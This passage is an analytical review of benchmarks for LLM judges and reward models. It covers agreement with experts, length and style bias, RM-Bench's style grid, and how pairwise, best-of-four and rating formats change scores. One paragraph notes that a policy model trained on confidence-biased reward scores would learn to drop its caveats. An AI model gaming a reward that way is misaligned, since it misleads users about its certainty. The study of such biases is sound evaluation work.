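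The knowledge errors are easier to see. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave a film's box office takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so this is about $2.1 billion, a real record that *Nezha 2* set in 2025. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash read *yi* as a billion, which made the sum ten times too large, and called it a fabrication. They penalized only one of the two reports for it, although both contained the same number.

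In a case about citations, the rejected report had no references but gave precise details, such as a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini chose it for being specific, although its output included a caveat that the citations might not be real. The other report had 40 references, but its gold label was based on the points it covered, so a judge that ignored references and counted points would also have got this item right.

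Liu and colleagues also removed the web links from the reports, and the generative judges' scores hardly changed. They describe this as robustness, but it also means that the links had almost no effect on the verdicts, as one would expect from judges that can't follow them. Human researchers do seem to check citations when they vote on answers to scientific questions on the platform presented in *SciArena* (2025). Citations that supported the answer raised its chance of winning, with a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it by almost the same amount.

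Some types of error come mostly from one model. When Liu and colleagues had a language model sort all the wrong verdicts, over 80% of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3-235B and about 80% of the layout errors came from DeepSeek-V3. A panel of different judges could outvote such mistakes, but it wouldn't help with the mismatch between judge and rubric, which was about equally common in all three models.

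(One of the published layout cases shouldn't be in the benchmark. The rejected report is four times as long as the chosen one, far outside the 10% limit, unless web links account for nearly all of the difference.)

### LongJudgeBench and the meaning of 50%

Chen and colleagues took the labels for LongJudgeBench from people. Its six datasets contain 1,944 test items, with responses averaging 9,250 tokens.

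| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 Chinese reports, on the four headings above | Three experts per report |
| RealDeepResearch | Logic, presentation and bias in 640 reports, kept as Word documents | Two annotators, with a third for large disagreements |
| SurGE | Structure and content of 164 scientific surveys | Two doctoral researchers per topic |
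| WritingPreferenceBench | Creativity, style and emotional effect in 263 pairs | Trained writing evaluators |
| VerifyBench | Whether 316 long chains of reasoning reach the right answer | At least two annotators per item |
| MA | Insight in 90 pairs of clinical reviews | Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology |

Chen and colleagues built RealDeepResearch themselves. Some of its prompts were meant to produce reports that sound authoritative but contain a hidden logical error. The annotators looked at each report as a whole and didn't check every fact.

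Before comparing any of these scores with 50%, one has to know how the benchmark treats ties. For the two sets of research reports, the judge rates each report separately, and Chen and colleagues turn the ratings into preferences between reports on the same question. A preference counts as correct only if it matches the human one exactly. Human scores are averages over several people and criteria, so they seldom tie. A judge that gives both reports an 8 has expressed no preference and loses the pair. If a judge ties a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and the human scores never tie, its accuracy is

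(1 − t)/2

With ties on 30% of pairs, guessing gets 35%.

A judge with an accuracy below 50% can still rank reports better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, given a plain prompt, had an accuracy of 35% on RealDeepResearch, but its ratings had a Spearman correlation of +0.35 with the human ratings. (Spearman's correlation is +1 when two rankings are in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.) GPT-5.2, judging the content of scientific surveys with a rubric, had an accuracy of 20% and a correlation of −0.34, so it tended to rank worse surveys above better ones.

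Chen and colleagues also count an item as wrong when the judge refuses to answer or the text is too long for the model. Refusals happened mainly with reports on criminal law. They describe their overall mean of 56% as slightly above a random baseline of 50%, but this comparison understates the judges' performance on any dataset where ties are common.

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the four most recent judges with four kinds of prompt. Each cell lists the results in the order plain prompt / rubric / reference material / rubric and reference material. The creative writing has no reference material.

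| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 47 / 71 / 56 / 70 | 59 / 72 / 68 / 71 | 60 / 71 / 69 / 70 | 64 / 72 / 67 / 69 |
| RealDeepResearch | 36 / 44 / 51 / 43 | 44 / 57 / 41 / 56 | 51 / 56 / 51 / 53 | 45 / 52 / 46 / 51 |
| Surveys, structure | 42 / 72 / 31 / 15 | 71 / 63 / 80 / 71 | 69 / 73 / 81 / 56 | 65 / 74 / 56 / 44 |
| Surveys, content | 33 / 20 / 23 / 20 | 78 / 61 / 74 / 63 | 75 / 65 / 62 / 60 | 71 / 62 / 56 / 57 |
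| Creative writing | 53 / 57 / – / – | 58 / 58 / – / – | 59 / 58 / – / – | 56 / 56 / – / – |
| Chains of reasoning | 71 / 69 / 82 / 81 | 60 / 56 / 89 / 81 | 62 / 60 / 82 / 76 | 58 / 62 / 85 / 82 |
| Clinical reviews | 41 / 39 / 44 / 42 | 46 / 39 / 48 / 44 | 51 / 48 / 44 / 47 | 54 / 52 / 57 / 54 |

The judges differ much more on some documents than on others. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scores 45 points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash on survey content but 11 points above it on chains of reasoning. A test on reasoning would therefore not help a developer choose a judge for surveys.

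Judges appear to do worst on the clinical reviews, with several scores below 50%, but there are only 90 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points. Each pair appears in both orders, and the judge gets credit for each order separately. GPT-5.2 picked the same position both times in 50 of the 90 pairs, which always earns half credit. To score 41% overall, it must have been right on only 12 of the other 40, if none of the verdicts were ties, whereas random guessing would get about 20. Either some of the human labels were ties that GPT-5.2 couldn't match, or it judged insight differently from the eight annotators.

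### When rubrics and references help

A rubric helped most on the DeepResearch Bench reports, raising GPT-5.2's score by 24 points and the other three judges' scores by 8 to 13. This fits the error analysis by Liu and colleagues, who used questions from the same source. If most wrong verdicts come from weighing the wrong qualities, telling the judge which qualities to weigh should prevent many of these errors.

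Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, because a judge that considers several criteria has more reasons to give one report a 7 and another an 8. With the rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%, but its Spearman correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.41. Kimi-K2.6 with a plain prompt had a lower accuracy, 64%, but a slightly higher correlation, 0.45. The ranking improved for all four recent judges, but by less than the accuracies suggest. There may be little room for further improvement, since the experts who scored these reports agreed with one another only 68% of the time.

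The same kind of help lowered all four judges' accuracy on survey content by 9 to 18 points. The experts had ranked each survey's content as a whole, and scores given criterion by criterion may not add up to the same ranking.

References made the biggest difference on chains of reasoning, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 60% to 89%. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two answers, rather than work out whether many steps of reasoning lead to the right answer, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

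No such shortcut exists for clinical reviews. Knowing what a published review concluded doesn't show which of two new reviews analyses the evidence more deeply. Adding the reference changed the four judges' scores by between −6 and +3 points, well within the margin of error. References helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 judge the structure of surveys but hurt GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6. The length of the prompts may be one reason. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average before adding a reference or a rubric, and some prompts in the benchmark exceeded the judge's limit.

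A study of shorter texts found references far more useful. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 annotators with writing backgrounds rate texts by language models, and checked whether GPT-5.2 ranked pairs of them the same way. On complete pieces written from a short instruction, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 92% of pairs when it had both a rubric and a reference, 72% without the rubric, and 56% without the reference. The percentages are all even, which suggests 50 pairs per task, but the 36-point drop without the reference is too large to be due to chance.

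GPT-5.2 is the same model that ranked surveys backwards in LongJudgeBench. The references in *RAVEL* average under 2,000 tokens and are mostly professional texts that Feng and colleagues derived the instructions from, so each reference is a direct example of what its instruction asks for. The texts being compared also came from models of very different strength, which makes many pairs easy once the judge knows what a good response looks like. A reference seems to help when it is short and resembles the ideal response, and LongJudgeBench includes many documents for which nobody has such a reference.

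### How closely judges agree with experts

The high scores on DeepResearch RewardBench measure agreement with rubrics that two language models applied. Scores are much lower in several studies that compared judges with experts who simply chose the document they preferred.

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews on topics they knew. People wrote some of the reviews, and language models and agents wrote the rest. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which scores 81.3% on the pairs in DeepResearch RewardBench, then judged 500 of the comparisons.

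| Question | Qwen3-235B with experts | Experts with each other | Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Suggestions for research | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The experts agreed closely about which review was more useful but hardly at all about which supported its claims better. On the second question, the judge matched the experts about as often as they matched each other, and no judge could do much better against labels this inconsistent. On every question, the two language models agreed with each other more than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts, so the models seem to share preferences that the experts don't.

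One shared preference may be for text written by language models. The experts ranked the human reviews first, while Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth out of ten. This preference could account for much of the gap between 61% and 81%. About 30% of the expert verdicts come from decisive matches between a human review and a model's, and the experts chose the human review in 77% of those matches. A judge that always chose the model's review would agree with the experts in the other 23%, so it would need to agree with them on about 77% of the remaining comparisons to reach 60.6% overall. The true figure for Qwen3-235B is probably lower, since it ranked the human reviews above those of two models.

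*SciArena* has no human-written answers, so that bias can't affect it, but judges still score low. GPT-4.1 matches 61.9% of 2,000 votes by researchers, DeepSeek-V3 60.5% and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash 57.8%. The same models score 20 to 30 points higher on DeepResearch RewardBench. Careless voting can't explain a gap that large. When a second expert checked 400 votes, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. If both make mistakes equally often and independently, 10% of the votes are wrong, and a judge that picks the better answer in 92% of pairs would still score 84%.

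The rest of the gap must come from differences in the documents or in what counts as better. Liu and colleagues removed comparisons on which their scorers disagreed, leaving the clearer ones. Researchers who vote can also value things that no rubric lists. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) collected the published checks of twelve benchmarks for long reports. For DeepResearch Bench, the model-applied scores matched expert preferences 71.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with the labels in DeepResearch RewardBench much more often than the scoring method behind many of those labels agreed with experts. The filtering and the human check will have narrowed this difference.

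Experts are an unreliable standard for testing judges because they often disagree with each other. Hwang and colleagues paid five experts to compare reports on computer science, which took 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three. Two experts gave the same verdict (a win for either report or a tie) on 55.0% of pairs, and the automatic scores matched the experts on 51.6%. With other language models as the judge, that second figure ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%. The experts had different priorities, with one caring most about relevance and coverage and another about whether every claim had a source.

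A benchmark that takes each label from one expert's vote will make a good judge look worse than it is, and using the majority vote of several experts helps. In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), with ten pairs of AI-written research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs.

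### Why classifiers trail on one benchmark and not the other

The best classifiers match the best generative judges in Long-form RewardBench but trail them by 24 points on pairwise comparisons in DeepResearch RewardBench. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which result should guide a developer choosing a reward model for long documents.

The choice of models can't be the explanation. Five judges appear in both benchmarks. On Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier and the two Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers all score between 71.5% and 74.9%. On pairs of research reports, the same two generative judges get 92% and 82%, and the same three classifiers get 64 to 68%. (The format matters too: GPT-4.1 loses its lead with three or four reports to choose from, though Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps its own.)

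Overlap between the developers of the judges and the labelling models doesn't explain the difference either. Models from OpenAI and Google supplied labels for both benchmarks, so GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each shared a developer with some of the labelling models in both. GPT-4.1 had a more direct advantage in DeepResearch RewardBench, because Liu and colleagues used it at an early stage to score some of the ResearcherBench reports. But Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, which weren't used for labelling, still beat the best classifier by 12 to 13 points.

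Length matching is a stronger candidate. Huang and colleagues didn't match lengths, and in four of the five parts of Long-form RewardBench the chosen responses are on average 33 to 55% longer than the rejected ones. A classifier that favours longer text would benefit from this, but would gain almost nothing in DeepResearch RewardBench. In the fifth part, reasoning, the difference is only 5%, and the Llama classifier is 18 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it is ahead on the other four. We would expect this pattern if length had been helping the classifier. But reasoning is also the only part that covers mathematics, uses pairs or has labels from a rule, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

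*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests judges on 1,800 pairs of creative writing responses with human labels and no large differences in length. Four classifiers averaged 52.7% accuracy and fourteen general models prompted as judges averaged 53.9%, so controlling for length did not by itself put generative judges ahead. One generative reward model trained to reason before its verdict, RM-R1 on a Qwen2.5 base, reached 81.8% in English, but two others from the same series got 57% and 63%. However, the responses are only loosely matched in length. The lengths of the chosen English responses vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the lengths within each pair differed by at most 10%.

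The type of document could also matter. Developers train most classifiers on chat responses, which provide little training in detecting that a report has left out half its subject. The part of Long-form RewardBench closest to research reports covers answers from retrieved documents, and the Llama classifier scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.1 on it. But the chosen answers in that part average about 1,000 tokens and are 55% longer than the rejected ones, so the result can't show how the classifier would do on long reports of equal length.

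Language models from different families may also share preferences, as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 did on literature reviews. If so, labels from any language model would favour generative judges in general. Both benchmarks use such labels, so shared preferences can't fully explain the conflict. They could still be inflating the generative judges' lead in DeepResearch RewardBench, and the uneven lengths in Long-form RewardBench could be hiding the same effect there.

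The published scores can't separate the effects of length, document type and shared taste, but two inexpensive experiments could. One is to rescore Long-form RewardBench using only comparisons between responses within 10% of each other in length. If the classifiers fall behind, length was raising their scores. The other is to run the classifiers on long documents with expert labels. Chen and colleagues tested no classifiers on LongJudgeBench, and *SciArena* compares only generative judges. If the generative judges' lead shrinks with expert labels, part of it came from agreement among language models.

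## Length and style as shortcuts to a high score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, and the chosen response is the longer one in 70 of them. A program that counts words and picks the longer response scores 70% without assessing their content. If the benchmark's makers match the lengths within each pair, the program's score falls to about 50%. If they select pairs in which the chosen response is usually shorter, it falls below 50%. The score of a reward model that favours long responses will also fall, but by less, because the rewards it assigns also depend on other things.

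Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher whatever their quality. Reward models learn it from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* cites an earlier finding that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Formatting, tone and expressions of confidence can have a similar effect, usually called style bias.

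### The length gap in Long-form RewardBench

Given the mean response lengths in Long-form RewardBench, a judge could score high by relying on length. The last column of the table roughly estimates the score of a judge that always picks the longest response.

| Part | Chosen, mean tokens | Rejected, mean tokens | Difference | Length-only judge, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% | 52% |
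| RAG | 995 | 640 | 55% | 58% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% | 46% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% | 54% |

Random guessing gets 25% on the first four parts and 50% on reasoning, which uses pairs. The estimates depend on how much the responses to a single prompt vary in length, which can't be determined from the means. They assume that the logarithm of length follows a normal curve and that a response one standard deviation above the typical length is 1.5 times that length. If it were twice that length, the figure for question answering would fall from 52% to 40%.

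GPT-4.1 scores 58% on question answering. That would be 18 points better than counting words if word counting scores 40%, but only six points better if it scores 52%. Both word-counting scores are guesses, and measuring the real one on the benchmark would take a few lines of code.

In chat and writing, the typical length gap is probably wider than 33%, because a few very long rejected responses could be narrowing the gap between the means. The longest rejected chat response has 32,723 tokens, almost four times as many as the longest chosen one. With about 1,000 rejected chat responses, each one of that size raises their mean by about 33 tokens.

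Huang and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that it doesn't necessarily indicate a bias, because detail is crucial in long responses and longer ones often contain more useful information. This is reasonable for many prompts. A bicycle repair guide that covers the brakes and the gears is longer and better than one that covers only the brakes. The chosen responses also come largely from big proprietary models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, so greater skill could explain why the chosen responses are both longer and better.

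However, the labels may have widened the gap. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models as judges on 50 pairs of responses, where one response was an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. Soumik counted a tie as the unbiased verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and +1 means the judge always picked the longer response. A second set of pairs compared the same content in Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and in plain prose.

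| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

GPT-4o, which scored the responses for Long-form RewardBench, is close to neutral on length and style, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then validated the results, favors longer and more heavily styled responses. Huang and colleagues kept an item only if Gemini preferred the chosen response to all three rejected ones, so this bias would have removed more of the items whose chosen response was short or plain.

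With 50 pairs, the margins of error on length reach 0.25, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer ones could not. Gemini's preference might still be partly justified, since some readers would find the expanded answers more useful. Markdown could also make a text easier to read, but two human annotators picked the Markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73 to 97% of the time.

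### The style grid in RM-Bench

A benchmark can separate style from correctness by giving the same answer in several styles. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how style can outweigh correctness, using three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly says "entanglement" instead. It gave 4.66 to a version of the wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

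RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, which by default were long and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a second version of each response, and summarised that to make a third. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups.

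| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons, the correct response also has the richer style, so a judge biased toward style can pick it without assessing correctness. In the Hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the richer style. A judge that always picked the longer response would score close to 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that always picked the shorter response would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, so neither bias helps the overall score.

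The first three rows below are from the original results of 2024. The others are more recent results that *Patterning in Practice* reprints.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
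| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on a larger dataset | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2024, the reward model with the highest average score did worse than chance on Hard. The strongest later model scores almost as well on Hard as on Easy. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs and had people and language models filter them, partly to remove such biases. But resistance to style can't fully explain its scores, because it also gained 22 points on Normal, where the two responses have the same style.

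RM-Bench's grid controls style unevenly. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, nearly nine times as many. In code, the averages are 503 and 628, so a Hard comparison there is a much milder test of length bias. The detailed chat answers with planted errors are also about 15% longer than the correct ones, which puts a judge that favours length at a slight disadvantage even on Normal. Because the concise chat answers average only 40 tokens, RM-Bench provides little evidence about style in responses thousands of tokens long.

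### How the opposite bias produces a high Hard score

Unusually, SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy in the table, so it seems to have favoured the plainer responses. Its Hard score was the highest of the 20 leading models in 2024, 13 points above the next best, yet it was worse than most of them at telling right responses from wrong ones when the styles matched.

An experiment in *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, produced the same pattern on purpose. The study trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 preference pairs, then retrained it after changing how much each pair counted. In one version, the weight of a pair depended only on length:

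weight = 0.97 − 2.47z

Here z is the number of words by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one, measured in standard deviations from the average pair. A pair with z = −1, where the chosen response is unusually short, gets a weight of 3.4. Above z = 0.39 the weight is negative, and the study's rule for negative weights is to swap the chosen and rejected responses. The retrained model therefore learned from many pairs that the shorter response was better, even though the original label was for the longer one. (Pairs with z beyond 1 in either direction kept a weight of 1.)

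| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Weights based on length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Weights from patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

The length-based weights raised Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 41. On Hard alone, the retrained model would rank above the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, but the retraining had only replaced one bias with its opposite, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by nine points. This was a single run that reused the weight strength from the study's main method without tuning it, so weaker length-based weights might do less damage.

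Patterning, the main method, estimates how each training pair affects the model's losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, then weights the pairs to reduce the bias. It worked best on chat. Averaged over five runs, chat accuracy was 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, compared with 90.5% and 29.9% before, and accuracy on Normal barely changed. The nearly equal scores on Easy and Hard indicate little net style bias. However, the weights were fitted to RM-Bench itself, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of the method. On code, the weights changed almost nothing. The model got only 52% on Normal there, and a model that can't distinguish working code from broken code has little except style to base its scores on.

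Correcting a reward model's scores after training can have the same effect. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an existing method that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that variation. With FsfairX, a classifier built on Llama 3 8B, the correction lowered the Easy score from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised the Hard score from 49.8% to 80.1%, while the overall score stayed at 71.3%.

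The same correction clearly helped on the original RewardBench, where it raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs in which the chosen response was longer, but rose from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. The correction therefore went too far on RM-Bench and, if anything, not far enough on RewardBench. A developer can't measure a reward model's length bias on one set of responses and safely remove that amount everywhere.

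Length is sometimes also part of what makes an answer correct. RM-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these, the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Patterning cut Easy accuracy on these prompts by 44 points. The study traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs of the same kind. Patterning had given these pairs low or negative weights because the chosen responses were so much longer than the rejected ones. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss to 13 points.

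### Bias in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now train against it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., March 2026) tested whether this has worked, using five classifiers and a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote three answers to each problem: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

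None of the five did. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, could hardly tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones instead became more likely to prefer the wrong answer once the right one was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses. A small model wrote the padding and may have introduced mistakes, which would make some of these verdicts more defensible.

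The direction of the bias also depends on the material. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B still rise with length (a Spearman correlation of 0.27), though much less than those of the DeBERTa model (0.61). Some of that correlation is presumably justified, because some of the longer responses are better. A report of a model's length bias therefore needs to include which prompts were used to measure it.

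Confidence is another shortcut to a high score. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five classifiers preferred the one without the hedge. A policy model trained on these scores would learn to drop its caveats whether or not it was likely to be right. The crowdworkers who found the fewest errors in the most confident responses had the same bias, so labels from similar annotators would not expose it.

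*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) compared five classifiers on three benchmarks that set style against quality. The first is the Hard part of RM-Bench. The second, JudgeBiasBench, pairs responses with versions rewritten to be superficially more or less appealing, and the study used its seven subsets on length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The third, Arena-StyleConflict, is a new set of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the user voted for the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

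| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% | 63.2% |

(The Hard scores pool all the items, whereas RM-Bench's own scoring gives its four parts equal weight. By that method InternLM2 would get about 47%.)

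The ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. InternLM2 ranks first by a wide margin on Arena-StyleConflict but last on JudgeBiasBench, while the Skywork model ranks first on JudgeBiasBench but second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. Resistance to style seems to involve more than one trait, which a single benchmark may not capture.

The scores on Arena-StyleConflict look terrible, but the way the pairs were selected makes them look worse than they are. Suppose that the longer response is truly better in 65% of all pairs with such a difference in length, and that 20% of votes are wrong, which was the estimate for Search Arena. The shorter response then wins 41% of the votes:

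0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.13 = 0.41

Of those votes, 32% (0.13 / 0.41) are mistakes. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs that the shorter response won, so a perfect judge would score 68%. Scores of 20 to 36% are far below that, so the bias is real. But a judge that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, and the benchmark has no Easy half on which that judge would score poorly.

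### Ways to control for length in a benchmark

The most direct remedy is to match the lengths of the responses within each comparison, as DeepResearch RewardBench does. However, this excludes every comparison in which the lengths differ, including those in which the longer response is better because it covers more. Developers need to know how a reward model handles such cases, because the candidates in best-of-N sampling vary in length. Matching lengths also does not control for formatting or tone.

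Statistical adjustment keeps all the comparisons and estimates the effect of length from them. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes how Arena-Hard-v2, a test of chat models, does this by adding relative response length to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks them. For a reward model benchmark with pairs, the equivalent would be to fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(chosen length / rejected length)

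where p is the chance that the reward model prefers the chosen response. The value of b measures how strongly its choices depend on length, and a gives its accuracy for responses of equal length. For example, if FsfairX's 95% and 78% on RewardBench came from pairs in which one response was exactly twice as long as the other, its accuracy at equal length would be about 89%.

The adjustment removes any quality that comes from length, since the formula treats useful detail and padding the same way. It also needs enough pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one. If a benchmark has hardly any, the estimated accuracy at equal length depends mostly on the formula.

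A style grid handles this better because every answer appears in every style, so style is unrelated to correctness by design. But a policy model wouldn't naturally produce the rewritten responses, and rewriting can change the substance. A 40-token summary of a 400-token answer may leave out the error that made the answer wrong. A concise version of a 10,000-token research report would be a different kind of document. The grid also can't test whether a reward model gives higher scores to extra detail when it is useful, since the same answer counts as better in all nine comparisons.

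LFQA-E and Preference Proxy Evaluations both report a length-only baseline, which takes little work and doesn't require discarding any items. However, it doesn't correct a reward model's score for length bias. If counting words scores 52% and a reward model scores 58%, the reward model may have relied on length for most of its correct choices or for none of them. Splitting its accuracy by whether the benchmark's preferred response is longer, as Shinoda and colleagues did for RewardBench, helps to tell these cases apart. A word counter gets every item right in one group and none in the other, while a reward model with no length bias should do about equally well in both, provided that the two groups are equally difficult.

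## How pairs, multiple choices, ratings and ties change the score

GPT-4.1 gets 74.6% on Long-form RewardBench when it sees all the responses to a prompt together, but 53.1% when it rates them one at a time. The prompts, responses and gold labels are the same both times. Any benchmark score therefore depends partly on how many responses the judge chooses from, whether it compares or rates them, and how the evaluator scores ties.

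### From two responses to four

| Task | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|
| Pick the better of two | 50% |
| Pick the best of three | 33% |
| Pick the best of four | 25% |
| Put three in the right order | 1 in 6, or 17% |
| Put four in the right order | 1 in 24, or 4% |

The format also changes the scores of judges that don't guess. Suppose a judge prefers the chosen response to any one rejected response 80% of the time. To get an item right in a best-of-four test, it has to prefer the chosen response to all three rejected ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the items right.

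Real comparisons aren't independent, because the same chosen response takes part in all three. A judge that scores responses at random wins half of its pairs, so independence would give it 12.5% in a best-of-four test. It actually gets 25%, since each of the four responses is equally likely to come top. Once the chosen response has beaten one rejected response, its random score is probably high, so its chance of beating the next one rises to 2/3, and its chance against the last to 3/4:

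1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The result for the 80% judge depends on how its losses fall. If it loses all three comparisons on a fifth of the items and none on the rest, it scores 80%. If it never loses more than one comparison per item, its losses affect 60% of the items and it scores 40%. The Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate between these extremes. Winning 80% of pairs means that exp(r) is four times as large for the chosen response as for a rejected one, and with three rejected responses the formula becomes

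4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57%

By the same formula, a judge that gets 85% of pairs right would score 65%. A five-point lead on pairs becomes an eight-point lead, which helps evaluators tell strong judges apart.

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2. Using the formula, we can roughly estimate that it would score about 87% in a best-of-four test as difficult as RewardBench, so the format may explain a little under half of the drop.

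### Why ratings produce lower scores than selection

Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on Long-form RewardBench in both formats.

| Judge | Overall: rating | Overall: selection | Question answering: rating | Question answering: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% | 36.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% | 14.2% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% | 20.3% | 58.0% |
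| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% | 9.3% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 57.1% |

The main cause is equal ratings. If a judge gives the chosen response an 8 and also gives a rejected response an 8, Huang and colleagues count the whole item as wrong. Classifiers output scores with many decimal places, which almost never tie, so the rule rarely lowers their accuracy.

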